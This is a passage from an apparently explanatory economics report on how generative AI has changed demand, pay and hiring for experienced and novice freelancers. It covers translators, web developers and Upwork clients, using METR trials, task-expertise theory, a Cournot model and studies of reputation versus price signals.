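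The second trial began in August 2025, after better tools had appeared, and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. Because this left out the tasks where AI helped most, METR believes the true gain was probably larger.

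Since the second trial, it is no longer safe to cite the first as evidence that AI does little for experts, even the ones in the trials. Neither trial included beginners, so neither can show whether AI narrowed or widened the gap between beginners and experts. A developer who becomes 18 percent faster still loses part of their lead if a beginner becomes 50 percent faster.

### Which part of the job does the machine take over?

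Experiments last weeks or months and keep the job fixed. Over a longer period, automation changes what the job involves and who can do it. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that automation's effect on pay depends on whether machines take over the harder or the easier parts of an occupation.

Their theory assumes that tasks differ in how much expertise they need. An expert task is one that few people can do without training, such as reconciling a company's accounts. Almost anyone can do an inexpert task, such as greeting a customer. The theory also assumes that a person who can do a hard task can do all the easier ones, but that someone who can do an easy task can't necessarily do the harder ones.

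An occupation combines tasks of different difficulty, and everyone who works in it must be able to do all of them, so the hardest task keeps people out. When a machine takes over that task, people with less training can do the rest of the job, so more of them enter and pay falls. If the machine takes over the easy tasks instead, the people who remain spend their time on the hard ones. Fewer people qualify, and pay rises.

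Autor and Thompson illustrate this with two kinds of clerk in the United States. Both did a lot of routine work that computers later took over, so a score based only on exposure to automation would predict a similar future for both.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, number | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Accounting clerks, hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
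| Inventory clerks, number | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks, hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

In 1980, inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks. Computers then took over the accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and left them the problems and decisions that need training. For inventory clerks, computers took over the demanding work of pricing and checking stock records, and left counting, weighing and shelving. By 2018, accounting clerks earned almost 50% more than inventory clerks (pay is adjusted for inflation).

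The example of the two clerks is not enough to establish the theory, so Autor and Thompson tested it on 303 occupations. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and judged how expert each task was from the words in its description, assuming that specialized work needs rare words that belong to one field. Occupations that lost expert tasks tended to have falling pay and growing employment, while those that lost inexpert tasks tended to have rising pay and shrinking employment.

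Taxi drivers once had to know a city's streets, but satellite navigation made that knowledge unnecessary. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson describes the result as "lower wages, but many more drivers."

An alternative explanation for the accounting clerks is that computers made each clerk so productive that firms needed fewer of them. Autor and Thompson accept that this is plausible, but rule it out by assuming that customers buy much more of a service when its price falls. The figures also describe occupations rather than individual workers, so an average wage can fall because many low-paid newcomers arrive, even if nobody already in the job takes a pay cut.

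Still, the theory suggests how a veteran could lose her experience premium without getting any worse at her work. If clients no longer need a person to do the hard task she has mastered, she has to compete with people who never learned it.

### What is the expert part of translation?

Suppose a freelancer translates a product catalogue. She drafts the translation, looks up technical terms, checks her draft against the original, fits it into the client's layout and answers his messages. Almost anyone could do the layout and the messages. Drafting requires a command of two languages, which kept most people out of the occupation. Checking requires it too, because a mistranslated sentence can still be fluent, and only someone who can read the original will notice the error.

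ChatGPT can write the draft translation, so its effect on translators depends mainly on how much skill the checking takes. A shop owner may only need a catalogue to read well, and someone who knows only the target language can check that. The remaining work then takes little expertise, so Autor and Thompson's theory predicts that more people will be able to do it and that it will pay less, as happened with the inventory clerks.

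When AI drafts the translation of a contract or a medicine leaflet, a mistake could lead to a lawsuit, so the client will want a qualified person to compare the two texts line by line. Checking is harder than drafting here, because the checker has to catch mistakes that look right. Fewer translators can do this work, so one with a long record in law or medicine should keep or even increase her pay premium. Legal translation has a high AI exposure score, but the score doesn't show whether the remaining work requires expertise.

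Qiao and colleagues treat translators as one group, so their results could combine experienced translators who lost their advantage on catalogues with others who kept it on contracts. Separating the two would require data on the kind of text in each job. If the theory is right, the extra losses of experienced translators should be concentrated in texts that clients are willing to leave unchecked.

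The theory predicts that more people will work in an occupation when a machine takes over its expert task, but this already looks wrong for translation, since translators on the platform found fewer jobs. The theory can partly account for this. Autor and Thompson find that the number of tasks an occupation loses matters separately from how expert those tasks were, and that occupations that lose many tasks shrink. The theory also assumes that somebody in the occupation must still do the remaining tasks. That was true of inventory clerks, since computers could not carry boxes. But a shop owner with an AI draft of his translated catalogue can do the layout himself, which leaves no job for a less expert translator.

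### AI that helps and AI that replaces

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) build a model in which who gains from AI depends on whether the AI can work alone. They call an AI that only gives advice a co-pilot, and one that can also do the job by itself a co-worker. The assistants at the software company and at Alibaba were co-pilots.

In the model, a person's knowledge is the share of problems she can solve alone. Someone who gets stuck can ask a person who knows more, but answering takes that person's time. Less knowledgeable people therefore do the routine work, and more knowledgeable people specialize in helping them with the hard cases. AI adds a large supply of agents that all have the same knowledge.

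Ide and Talamàs plot a case in which AI can solve 42.5 percent of problems and a helper answers a question in half the time a worker takes to attempt a problem. People's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Solving the model's equations for this case gives the incomes below, where 1 is what a person would earn by working alone and solving every problem.

| Person | No AI | AI as co-pilot only | AI as co-worker |
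|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, who can solve nothing alone | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Person who knows as much as the AI | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Expert, who can solve everything | 1.58 | 1.56 | 2.00 |

An AI co-pilot narrows the income gap between novices and experts. Novices can solve every problem the AI can, and they keep the proceeds because its advice is free. Experts earn slightly less. The well-informed workers they help don't switch to the AI, but experts have to pay them more because the AI competes with human helpers.

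An AI co-worker has the opposite effect. It does the novice's job, and the best helpers stop helping him and supervise AI agents instead. The expert gains because AI agents are cheap to employ. Without AI, she helps about eight and a half well-informed human workers. Each produces 1, of which she pays out 0.81 and keeps 0.19. AI agents know less, so she has time to help only three and a half, but each costs 0.425 and leaves her 0.575. Her income rises from 1.58 to 2.00.

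In this example, an AI co-worker does the most harm to the person whose knowledge matches the AI's, because firms can rent an exact substitute. As the AI improves, the person who loses most is a more skilled one. If the AI can solve 85 percent of problems, someone at that level sees their earnings fall from 1.00 to 0.85, while the novice's rise from 0.36 to 0.43 because the AI is now good enough to be worth asking. The expert still earns 2.00. AI could hurt experienced workers more than beginners in this way, but it would need to be about as good as the typical experienced worker. Among experienced workers, only those clearly better than the AI would then gain.

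If ChatGPT was about as good as an experienced translator at ordinary texts in 2023, this case resembles the pattern that Qiao and colleagues report. But the resemblance is weak evidence, because in the model there are no reviews or reputations, everyone finds work, and knowledge is a single scale, so an AI can't be better than a translator at grammar and worse at law. The result for experts also holds only while the AI is worse than the best people, who lose too if it matches them.

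Ide and Talamàs point out that the experiments that found AI narrowing skill gaps all tested co-pilots, so their results may not apply to AI that works alone. They cite a study that found firms advertised fewer low-level office jobs and more executive jobs after ChatGPT's release, as if they saw AI as a cheap junior employee. The distinction between co-pilots and AI that works alone has also been shifting. In METR's second trial, some developers gave a whole task to an AI agent and worked on something else while it ran, which is closer to supervising a co-worker than to taking advice.

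On a freelance platform, the same program can assist a worker or replace her. A translator can use ChatGPT as a co-pilot to draft faster, but her client can also use it instead of hiring her, even if he knows nothing about translation and doesn't supervise the program. Noy and Zhang's participants benefited from saving 40 percent of their time because the experiment paid them for the finished text however they produced it. A client who discovers that a freelancer's text came almost unchanged from ChatGPT has little reason to keep paying for the time she still spends on it.

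The two uses should have different effects in the data. If AI only helped weaker translators catch up, they should have gained some of the work that veterans lost. In Qiao and colleagues' study, the less experienced translators lost work too. Levelling may still have shifted some of the remaining work to them, but it can't explain why both groups lost work.

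## How does a smaller lead become lost market share?

AI narrows the gap by improving weaker workers' performance, but stronger workers remain the better choice, so it isn't obvious why they should lose work. In Qiao and colleagues' model, AI lowers both workers' costs and clients' demand. The model doesn't include experience, but a small extension shows when experienced workers lose market share.

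Interviews with Bangladeshi freelancers in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) illustrate both changes. Of the 30 freelancers, 21 used generative AI in their work, 16 thought it was replacing work, and 13 were in both groups. One of those 13, the graphic designer Mostafizur Rahman, said AI takes at most 15 minutes to make a logo that used to take him three to five days, and that many people are losing their jobs as a result.

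### The inflection point

Qiao and colleagues use a Cournot model, which the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot devised in 1838. Each seller chooses how much to offer, and the total sets a single price for everyone. In their version, *n* workers offer the same service:

price = S(a) − b × total quantity

cost of one unit = (1 − a)c

Here *a* is the share of the work that AI can do, from 0 to 1, and *c* is what a unit costs the worker to produce without AI. S(a) is the price at which clients would stop buying altogether, and *b* is how fast the price drops as workers offer more. As AI improves, each unit costs the worker less, but S(a) also falls because more clients use AI instead of hiring.

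A worker offers more until one more unit would add nothing to her profit. That unit earns her the price minus its cost, but it also lowers the price of everything else she sells. She therefore stops at the quantity *q* where the price minus the unit cost equals bq. Since all *n* workers are identical, the price is S(a) − bnq, and solving for *q* gives:

q = [S(a) − (1 − a)c] / [b(n + 1)]

Each worker's sales, q, depend on the gap between S(a) and the unit cost. As AI improves, the cost falls at the rate *c* and S changes at the rate S′(a), which is negative. The gap widens while S′(a) + c is positive and narrows once it is negative. The inflection point is where S′(a) + c = 0. Profit is bq², so it peaks at the same point.

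Qiao and colleagues assume that S falls slowly at first and faster later, because early users recommend AI to others, know-how spreads and companies build specialized software. They also assume that S falls more slowly than costs at the start and faster at the end. Together, these assumptions guarantee exactly one inflection point. If instead the clients most willing to switch left immediately and the rest stayed loyal, workers could lose first and gain later.

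In the invented example below, two identical workers each have a cost of 40 without AI, *b* is 1 and S(a) = 100 − 40a². The slope S′(a) is −80a, so the inflection point is at a = 0.5.

| Share of work AI can do | S(a) | Unit cost | Units per worker | Price | Earnings per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 20.0 | 60.0 | 1,200 |
| 0.25 | 97.5 | 30 | 22.5 | 52.5 | 1,181 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 20 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 1,011 |
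| 0.75 | 77.5 | 10 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 731 |
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 400 |

The price falls at every step, so earnings fall even before the inflection point. The worker is still better off until then, because each unit takes her less time. A fall in earnings therefore doesn't show that AI has passed that point, and the number of jobs is a better indicator.

### An experienced worker and a novice

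The next example, which is not from Qiao and colleagues' study, gives an experienced worker a cost of 20 and a novice, who takes twice as long, a cost of 40. When *b* is 1, each worker's best quantity is (S − 2 × their own cost + their rival's cost)/3. If S is 100, the experienced worker sells (100 − 40 + 40)/3 = 33.3 units and the novice sells (100 − 80 + 20)/3 = 13.3.

| | S | Costs | She sells | He sells | Her share |
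|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 20 and 40 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 71% |
| AI halves costs, demand unchanged | 100 | 10 and 20 | 33.3 | 23.3 | 59% |
| AI halves costs, demand falls | 60 | 10 and 20 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 67% |
| AI halves costs, demand falls further | 40 | 10 and 20 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 80% |
| Demand falls, costs unchanged | 60 | 20 and 40 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 100% |

When AI halves both workers' costs and S falls to 60, she loses 40 percent of her sales and he loses 25 percent of his, so her market share falls from 71 to 67 percent. She is still twice as fast as he is, but AI saves him 20 on each unit and saves her only 10. At S = 60, she sells 20 units whether or not AI cuts costs, because his cost is exactly twice hers and his saving therefore cancels out the effect of hers on her sales.

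If demand falls to 60 and costs stay the same, the price drops to 40, which equals the novice's cost. He sells nothing, and the experienced worker takes the whole market. A fall in demand alone therefore hurts the novice first.

The general condition follows from the ratio of their sales. If AI multiplies both costs by (1 − a), her sales divided by his are:

1 + 3(his cost − her cost) / [S(a)/(1 − a) − 2 × his cost + her cost]

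The formula uses costs without AI, so AI affects the ratio only through S(a)/(1 − a). Her share falls only if this term rises, meaning demand shrinks proportionally less than costs. In the example, the term rises from 100 to 60/0.5 = 120. The same condition applies to any number of workers, as long as they all still find some work.

Both workers lose sales, and the experienced one loses the larger percentage, only if demand falls moderately. When AI halves costs, this requires S to end up between 50 and 70. If S is above 70, the novice gains work. If it is below 50, he loses a larger percentage than the experienced worker does. At exactly 50, both lose half their sales, a case that matters because the translators' estimates may reflect equal percentage losses.

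The veteran's share also falls whenever AI increases the total amount of work. Total work grows only while S falls by less than the average cost does. S must be higher than the average cost for anyone to sell, so S then also falls by a smaller percentage than the average cost does. Beginners should therefore gain more than veterans in a growing occupation.

Web development may fit the extended model at least as well as translation does, although the estimates appear to contradict it by showing that jobs rose about equally for both groups. The estimates are in logarithms, which may obscure a larger percentage gain for the less experienced. If experienced developers averaged one job a month and the others 0.18, as in the earlier translation example, the estimates would mean gains of about 14 percent for the experienced and 39 percent for the others.

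### What the model leaves out

In a Cournot model, everyone receives the same price for the same service, so clients don't pay the experienced worker extra for quality. She earns more because she works faster and sells more. In a real market, she could also lose work if AI narrowed the gap in quality, even if nobody's costs changed. Clients who rely on her reviews may keep hiring her, though, even after her lead has shrunk.

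The novice wins market share only because the price falls, from 53 to 30 in the example where AI halves costs and S falls to 60. But Hui and colleagues found that prices on Upwork did not fall significantly in the first months after ChatGPT's release. If prices barely move, clients don't benefit from lower costs, and who loses work depends more on whom clients prefer at existing prices.

The number of workers is also fixed. Suppose a third person has a cost of 60, so she can't compete before AI, when the price is 53. If AI halves everyone's costs and demand stays at 100, she can enter. The three workers then sell 30, 20 and 10 units. The experienced worker's sales fall by a tenth, and her share falls to 50 percent.

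Something like this happened in programming. In *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) analysed job posts and bids on a large freelance platform from September 2021 to August 2023, comparing the small submarkets most exposed to ChatGPT with the rest. Bids fell by about 21 percent in exposed submarkets outside programming, but by only about 8 percent in programming ones. New registrations did not explain the difference, so Liu and colleagues conclude that freelancers already on the platform had moved into programming, which pays about 44 percent more per job.

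More established freelancers shifted further toward programming. Among people whose earlier bids had all been in exposed submarkets, those with a perfect rating raised the programming share of their bids by 7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for the rest. But 75 percent of freelancers had no reviews, so this mostly compares people with a record to people without one. It still shows that experienced freelancers can switch to other work, an option the model leaves out. A translator who takes programming jobs instead sells fewer translations, which could look like losing market share to beginners.

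### Thirteen occupations and two versions of ChatGPT

Qiao and colleagues tested the inflection point on translation, web development and eleven other occupations. ChatGPT first ran on GPT-3.5, and OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. The researchers estimated the effect of ChatGPT's release on the number of jobs per freelancer, and then the additional effect of GPT-4. If there is only one inflection point, an occupation may gain twice, gain and then lose, or lose twice, but it should never lose first and gain later.

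The table gives log changes relative to construction designers, with an asterisk for estimates that are significant at the 5 percent level.

| Occupation | First release | Additional effect of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | −0.074* | −0.025 |
| Business writing | −0.045* | −0.043* |
| Language tutoring and interpretation | −0.037 | −0.044 |
| Information security | +0.106* | −0.064 |
| Financial planning | +0.100* | −0.032 |
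| Community management | +0.110* | −0.023 |
| Corporate and contract law | +0.126* | −0.005 |
| Web development | +0.061* | +0.001 |
| Game design | +0.070* | +0.026 |
| Project management | +0.078* | +0.027 |
| Data mining | +0.124* | +0.036 |
| Marketing strategy | +0.131* | +0.074* |
| Photography | +0.139* | +0.094* |

As Qiao and colleagues expected, no occupation lost work after the first release and then gained work after GPT-4. But only three occupations lost work after the first release, so only those three could have contradicted the expectation. If a coin toss had decided whether each of them gained or lost work after GPT-4, all three would have lost again one time in eight.

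GPT-4 supposedly pushed the four occupations that gained and then lost work past the inflection point. None of the four later declines is significant at the 5 percent level, and the one for law is practically zero. Even afterwards, freelancers in all four occupations had more work, relative to the designers, than before ChatGPT. This is compatible with the model, in which work can decline from its peak and still be above its starting level. The estimate of the first effect also covers a very short period, because the study leaves out November and December 2022 and GPT-4 arrived in March 2023.

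Photography is a bigger problem for the model. ChatGPT can do almost none of a photographer's work, so in the model it should barely change costs or demand. Yet photographers gained more than anyone else. One possible reason is that construction designers lost work for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a slump in building. That would make all thirteen estimates too high, and some apparent gains would really be losses. Web development had one of the smallest gains, so it would be among the first to turn into a loss.

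Qiao and colleagues also counted all the jobs clients filled in the eleven additional occupations. The total fell in business writing and in language tutoring and interpretation, and rose in the other nine. They could not do this for translation or web development, because those markets were too large for the platform's search limits. The evidence that web developers gained comes only from following individual freelancers.

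### Has web development crossed the point?

Two studies of job posts found that demand for programmers was already falling in 2023. Liu and colleagues estimate that posts fell by about 20 percent in exposed submarkets, with no significant difference between programming and other work. *Who Is AI Replacing?* found that posts fell 30 percent for writing, 21 percent for software and web development and 10 percent for engineering, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*.

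These results don't necessarily contradict Qiao and colleagues, who counted accepted jobs among freelancers with a track record. Many posts never lead to a hire, so established developers could have won more jobs while clients posted fewer. But that would require clients to fill a larger share of their posts or other developers to lose work, and neither can happen in a model with identical workers.

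By 2025, demand for repetitive coding seemed to have dipped, while clients still wanted experienced developers for complex projects, according to Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study*, which is based on Upwork's own data. Freelancers who did a substantial amount of coding earned 11 percent more than in November 2022 for the same jobs. This increase seems to conflict with the model, in which better AI always lowers the price, but it could happen if AI had left developers with the harder work.

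AI can now do much more of a web developer's job than it could in 2023, when Qiao and colleagues thought its use was mostly limited to checking code, finding functions and suggesting basic modules. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports a benchmark in which AI agents build web applications from short specifications. Nine recent models scored between 86 and 92 percent on tests of whether the applications worked. The tests did not cover security or later maintenance.

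Evidence that clients have stopped buying is weaker. In a 2026 McKinsey survey cited by Malo and colleagues, 32 percent of respondents said their organization had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the software with AI. But packaged software rose from 46.3 to 49.6 percent of American software investment between 2022 and 2025. Neither figure measures freelance work directly, and a company that builds its own tool might hire a freelancer to help. For small websites, *Small business owners are ditching web developers for AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that job postings for WordPress, PHP and HTML fell by more than half, though this figure comes from the trade press.

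*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* provides more direct evidence. It compares each category's share of Upwork job posts between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The platform in Qiao and colleagues' study uses the same category names, so the two sets of results are easy to compare.

| Category | Jobs per freelancer after ChatGPT's release, to October 2023 | Share of Upwork posts, 2025 to 2026 |
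|---|---|---|
| Web development | +6% | −1.98 points |
| Financial planning | +8% | −0.10 points |
| Corporate and contract law | +13% | +0.49 points |
| Marketing strategy | +21% | +0.20 points |
| Business writing | −8% | −0.10 points |

Web development lost more share than any other category. Mobile development gained the most, 2.27 points, so clients may have moved from websites to apps, or begun to describe similar projects differently. Together, the two categories gained a little share.

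A field's share of Upwork jobs can rise while its number of jobs falls, because Upwork as a whole is shrinking. GigRadar's *Upwork market data for Q2 2026* (2026), from a vendor, counted 448,118 jobs from April to June, 14.2 percent fewer than in the previous quarter. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), on a Chinese business news site, cites a drop of 19.1 percent for the market in the first half of 2026. If that drop is measured against the first half of 2025, posts for financial planning fell by more than a third, posts for marketing strategy fell by about 5 percent even though their share grew, and posts for mobile development rose by about 14 percent.

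Web development and financial planning have therefore probably passed the point where AI brings freelancers more work. The evidence for marketing and law is mixed. According to Huxiu, the analytics firm Vollna found fewer job posts in 11 of Upwork's 12 main categories in 2025, including 32 percent fewer in writing, 20 percent fewer in translation and 27 percent fewer in IT and networking. The decline is so broad that AI may not be the only cause.

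index.vn's *Upwork Q1 earnings call highlights* reports that Upwork executives saw no major category shifts tied to AI in the first quarter of 2026. They estimated that AI threatened about 10 percent of spending on the platform, down from 11 percent a year earlier. But that share would also fall if clients had already stopped paying for the most vulnerable work.

Beginners appear to be losing the most in this decline. Huxiu reports that entry-level posts fell from nearly 15 percent of Upwork's total in 2024 to under 9 percent in 2025. Their number then fell 29.3 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1 percent for the whole market. This resembles the two-worker example in which demand falls faster than costs, and it is the opposite of what Qiao and colleagues found among translators in 2023. However, entry-level posts are an imperfect measure of beginners' work, because beginners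 can also win jobs that ask for more experience.

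## Do clients now hire less on experience and more on price?

In the Cournot model, clients don't care who does the work, so everyone receives the same price. Real clients read reviews, and many pay more for a freelancer with a long record. If AI leads them to treat workers as interchangeable and choose by price, which is called commoditization, a veteran could lose her advantage without getting any worse at her job. A study of Upwork contracts found some signs of this. But research on Freelancer.com suggests that reputation now counts for more, because clients can no longer learn much from a well-written proposal.

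### Why would clients become less choosy?

In *The Commoditization of Labor*, Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026) explain how technology can make workers interchangeable without replacing them. Their examples come from warehouses, call centres and fast food rather than AI. Warehouse workers used to have to remember where products were, but now they follow directions on a handheld device. The warehouse still needs someone to walk to the shelf, but a new worker can soon do the job almost as well as an experienced one.

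In their model, a job consists of many tasks, and a person carries out all of them. The firm standardizes a share *s* of the tasks, so that the result depends only on its technology, as with coffee from an espresso machine. The results of the other tasks depend on the worker. The job's output is:

output = z^s × ω^(1 − s)

Here *z* is the quality of the firm's technology and *ω* is how good the worker is at this job. The table shows how much more a firm gets from a worker who is twice as good as another.

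| Share of tasks standardized | Extra output from the better worker |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 0.63 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 7% |
| 1 | 0% |

As standardization spreads, firms become less picky and fill their vacancies more easily. They can then pay less relative to what their workers produce, because anyone who leaves is easy to replace. Kim (2026), in *Discussion of "The Commoditization of Labor"*, reports that when the largest firms in the model raise *s* from 0.5 to 0.63, their pay advantage over small firms falls from 50 to 30 percent.

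The model doesn't include experience. Workers are identical until they meet a firm, and chance then determines how well they suit the job. The implication for veterans follows only if experience raises *ω*, in which case their extra output shrinks as *s* rises. The fall in pay also depends on jobs continuing after the people who hold them leave, whereas a freelance job ends when the client has the translation. The part of the theory that applies to freelancers is that clients have less reason to be choosy when the result barely depends on whom they hire.

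### Measuring what clients value

Siddiq and Zhang tested for commoditization with the records of 49,610 Upwork freelancers, who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They divided what a client can see about a freelancer into four blocks:

- self-presentation, such as the profile's title, description and skill tags
- credentials, meaning education, earlier employment and portfolio
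- reputation, which covers past contracts, clients' comments, ratings and badges
- price, the posted hourly rate

They call the first three blocks human capital signals.

Most of this information is text, so the researchers used a language model to convert each block of text into 384 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the researchers didn't have to decide in advance which skills or degrees matter. For each quarter, they then fitted an equation that predicts how many contracts a freelancer won from the embeddings, the ratings and the hourly rate. To avoid overstating its accuracy, they predicted each freelancer's contracts with a version fitted to other people. The predictions explained about a third of the variation in contracts. Proposals and positions in search results, which the researchers could not observe, probably account for some of the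 rest.

To find out how much each block contributed, the researchers used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. Suppose reputation alone raises a freelancer's predicted work by 0.30 above the average, price alone raises it by 0.10, and the two together raise it by 0.34. Reputation adds 0.30 if it enters the equation first and 0.24 if it enters after price, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.27. The same calculation gives price 0.07, and the two values add up to 0.34. With four blocks, they had to fit the equation with all 16 possible combinations of them.

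Finally, they used difference-in-differences to test whether the Shapley values changed more in occupations more exposed to AI. The table compares translation, the most exposed occupation, with an unexposed one.

| | Change since ChatGPT's release | Change in the last four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Self-presentation | −2.8% | −3.9% |
| Credentials | −2.4% | −3.2% |
| Reputation | −2.9% | −3.5% |
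| All human capital signals | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Price | +1.1% | +1.8% |

The changes were still growing in March 2026, more than three years after the release. Siddiq and Zhang conclude that demand in exposed occupations now depends less on human capital and more on price. They add that AI-written profiles cannot fully explain this, because clients seem to discount degrees and work history as much as the descriptions freelancers write themselves.

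### What does the 7.8 percent mean?

The 7.8 percent is the part of the fall in translators' predicted work that the equation attributes to their human capital signals. It does not mean that clients give human capital 7.8 percent less weight than they used to, because a Shapley value measures how far a block of information moves a freelancer's predicted work above or below the average.

The values of the four blocks add up to predicted work, so their total must fall when an occupation loses work. In the most exposed occupation, contracts fell by 0.0725 in log terms, and the four values fell by a total of 0.0706. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the total decline is mechanical and say the interesting result is how it divides among the blocks.

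That division is also hard to interpret. Suppose clients order fewer translations but choose among translators as they did before. A translator's profile title, past employers and past contracts all reveal her occupation, so the equation would associate this kind of text with less work. The values of all three human capital blocks would fall, even though clients cared as much about degrees and reviews as before. The embeddings do contain a lot of information about occupation. When the researchers matched each freelancer with the one whose self-presentation was most similar, the two worked in the same broad category 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.6 percent for random pairs.

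An hourly rate reveals much less about someone's occupation, which may be why the value of price did not fall too. Its small rise is more interesting because it happened while total demand was falling and also appears with a more flexible prediction method. But the value of price was already changing differently in exposed occupations before ChatGPT's release, by about a seventh as much as the later effect.

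### Strong profiles and cheap freelancers

Siddiq and Zhang ran two further tests that bear more directly on whether experienced freelancers lost their advantage. In the first, they ranked freelancers by how much their human capital signals had raised their predicted work before ChatGPT, then compared the top half with the bottom half. In the second, they compared freelancers in the upper half of hourly rates with those in the lower half. Both tests measured whether the gap in work between the two halves narrowed more in exposed occupations.

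| Extra narrowing of the gap in the most exposed occupation | Strong and weak profiles | High and low rates |
|---|---|---|
| Since ChatGPT's release | 6.2% | 3.2% (not significant) |
| In the last four quarters | 10.3% | 7.9% |

In the price test, work moved towards cheap freelancers. This rules out one explanation for why price became a better predictor of demand in the earlier results, which is that clients were treating a high rate as a sign of quality now that everything else was easier to fake. The two tests are also fairly independent, because freelancers with strong profiles were only slightly more likely to charge high rates.

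The statistical evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. AI exposure varies by occupation, so the study effectively compares 102 job categories rather than 49,610 people. Siddiq and Zhang checked this by shuffling the exposure scores among the categories 2,000 times and repeating the analysis. In 35 percent of the shuffles for the whole period, and 17 percent for the last four quarters, the gap between strong and weak profiles changed at least as much, in either direction, as it did with the real scores. The equivalent figures for the price test were 41 and 12 percent. But both gaps narrowed by as much as they did with the real scores in only 4.4 percent of shuffles for the whole period and 0.5 percent for the last four quarters.

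The test of strong profiles has the same problem as the finding about translators. Siddiq and Zhang add one to every count before taking logarithms, which makes the same percentage loss look larger for busier freelancers, and those with strong profiles were much busier. Suppose everyone in the stronger half won 1.72 contracts a quarter and everyone in the weaker half won 0.35. These numbers are invented, but they match the sample's average logarithm, about 0.65 after adding one to every count. If both groups lose 16 percent of their contracts in the most exposed occupation, and nobody loses any in an unexposed one, the stronger half's logarithm falls by 0.107 and the weaker half's by 0.042. The difference, 0.064, matches the researchers' estimate. The result is therefore compatible with freelancers losing the same share of their work whether their profiles are strong or weak.

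The price test is less vulnerable to this, since the expensive and cheap halves had more similar amounts of work at the start. It relies on the hourly rates that freelancers posted in March 2026, but rates seem to change little. What freelancers earned per hour before ChatGPT had a correlation of 0.85 with their 2026 rates. The shift towards cheaper freelancers since early 2025 is the study's best evidence of commoditization.

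Neither test measures experience itself. A strong profile can reflect a good degree or a well-written description as well as a long record, and a newcomer to Upwork can charge a high rate. But the price result agrees with Hui and colleagues, who found that writers with higher rates lost more income, while the number of past jobs made no detectable difference. High rates therefore seem to have put freelancers on Upwork at more risk than experience did.

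### When anyone can write a good proposal

Clients may also have changed how they hire because AI made some information about freelancers less useful. In economists' standard account, from Michael Spence, a signal is informative if good workers can produce it more easily than weak ones. A tailored proposal used to meet this condition because a programmer who understood the job could quickly describe how she would do it, while one who didn't was better off pasting the same paragraph into every application.

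Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, a large platform similar to Upwork. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications to them. They used a language model to grade how closely each proposal addressed the job, from 0 to 18. Proposals that were nearly identical to another by the same freelancer got no credit for tailoring.

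Before ChatGPT, improving a proposal by one standard deviation raised a freelancer's chances of winning the job as much as cutting her bid by $26. Clients had good reason to value tailoring, because freelancers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it more and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Among hired freelancers, those whose proposals were one standard deviation better were about five percentage points more likely to do so.

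In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that writes a proposal at the click of a button. In the spring and summer of 2024, proposals written with it averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Freelancers who spent longer on a proposal with the tool got lower scores. A high score no longer predicted a five-star job. Clients also valued high scores less, and a score one standard deviation higher was now worth the same to them as a $15 lower bid, even though a standard deviation covered more points than before.

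This comparison can't separate the loss of the signal from everything else that AI changed about coding work. Galdin and Silbert therefore estimated a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals revealed nothing while everything else stayed the same. In the simulation, clients hired from the most able fifth of freelancers 19 percent less often and from the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Average winning bids fell by 5 percent. Clients were better off by less than 1 percent, because the lower prices more than made up for the weaker work.

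More able freelancers lose in the simulation partly because they tend to ask for more money. When clients can't see who is better, they choose more by price, and the most able freelancers can't always afford to match low bids. Very able freelancers with very high rates lost the most, with clients hiring them 24 percent less often. This resembles commoditization, in which clients know who is better but no longer think it matters, except that clients in the simulation care about ability as much as ever and can't tell who has it.

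These results come from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert could not test anyone's skills, so they inferred a freelancer's ability from how much effort she put into her proposals and how much she bid. Ability in this sense is not years of experience, and may be closer to the opposite. They split freelancers into 14 groups by region and by how quickly people applied, and in every group, those who had never won a job on the platform had higher average ability than those with the best reputations. This is probably because newcomers had to rely on their proposals, while established freelancers could rely on their records. The differences are small compared with the variation within each group, but they mean we can't assume that the ablest fifth of freelancers in the simulation are veterans.

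### Does reputation matter more now?

If clients learn less from proposals, they may rely more on reviews and work history, because AI can't give a freelancer a record of satisfied clients. This would help experienced freelancers. Galdin and Silbert's estimates of what clients were willing to pay for suggest that this shift happened.

| Value of a one-standard-deviation improvement, as a cut in the bid | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
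|---|---|---|
| Tailored proposal | $26 | $15 |
| Reputation score | $28 | $46 |

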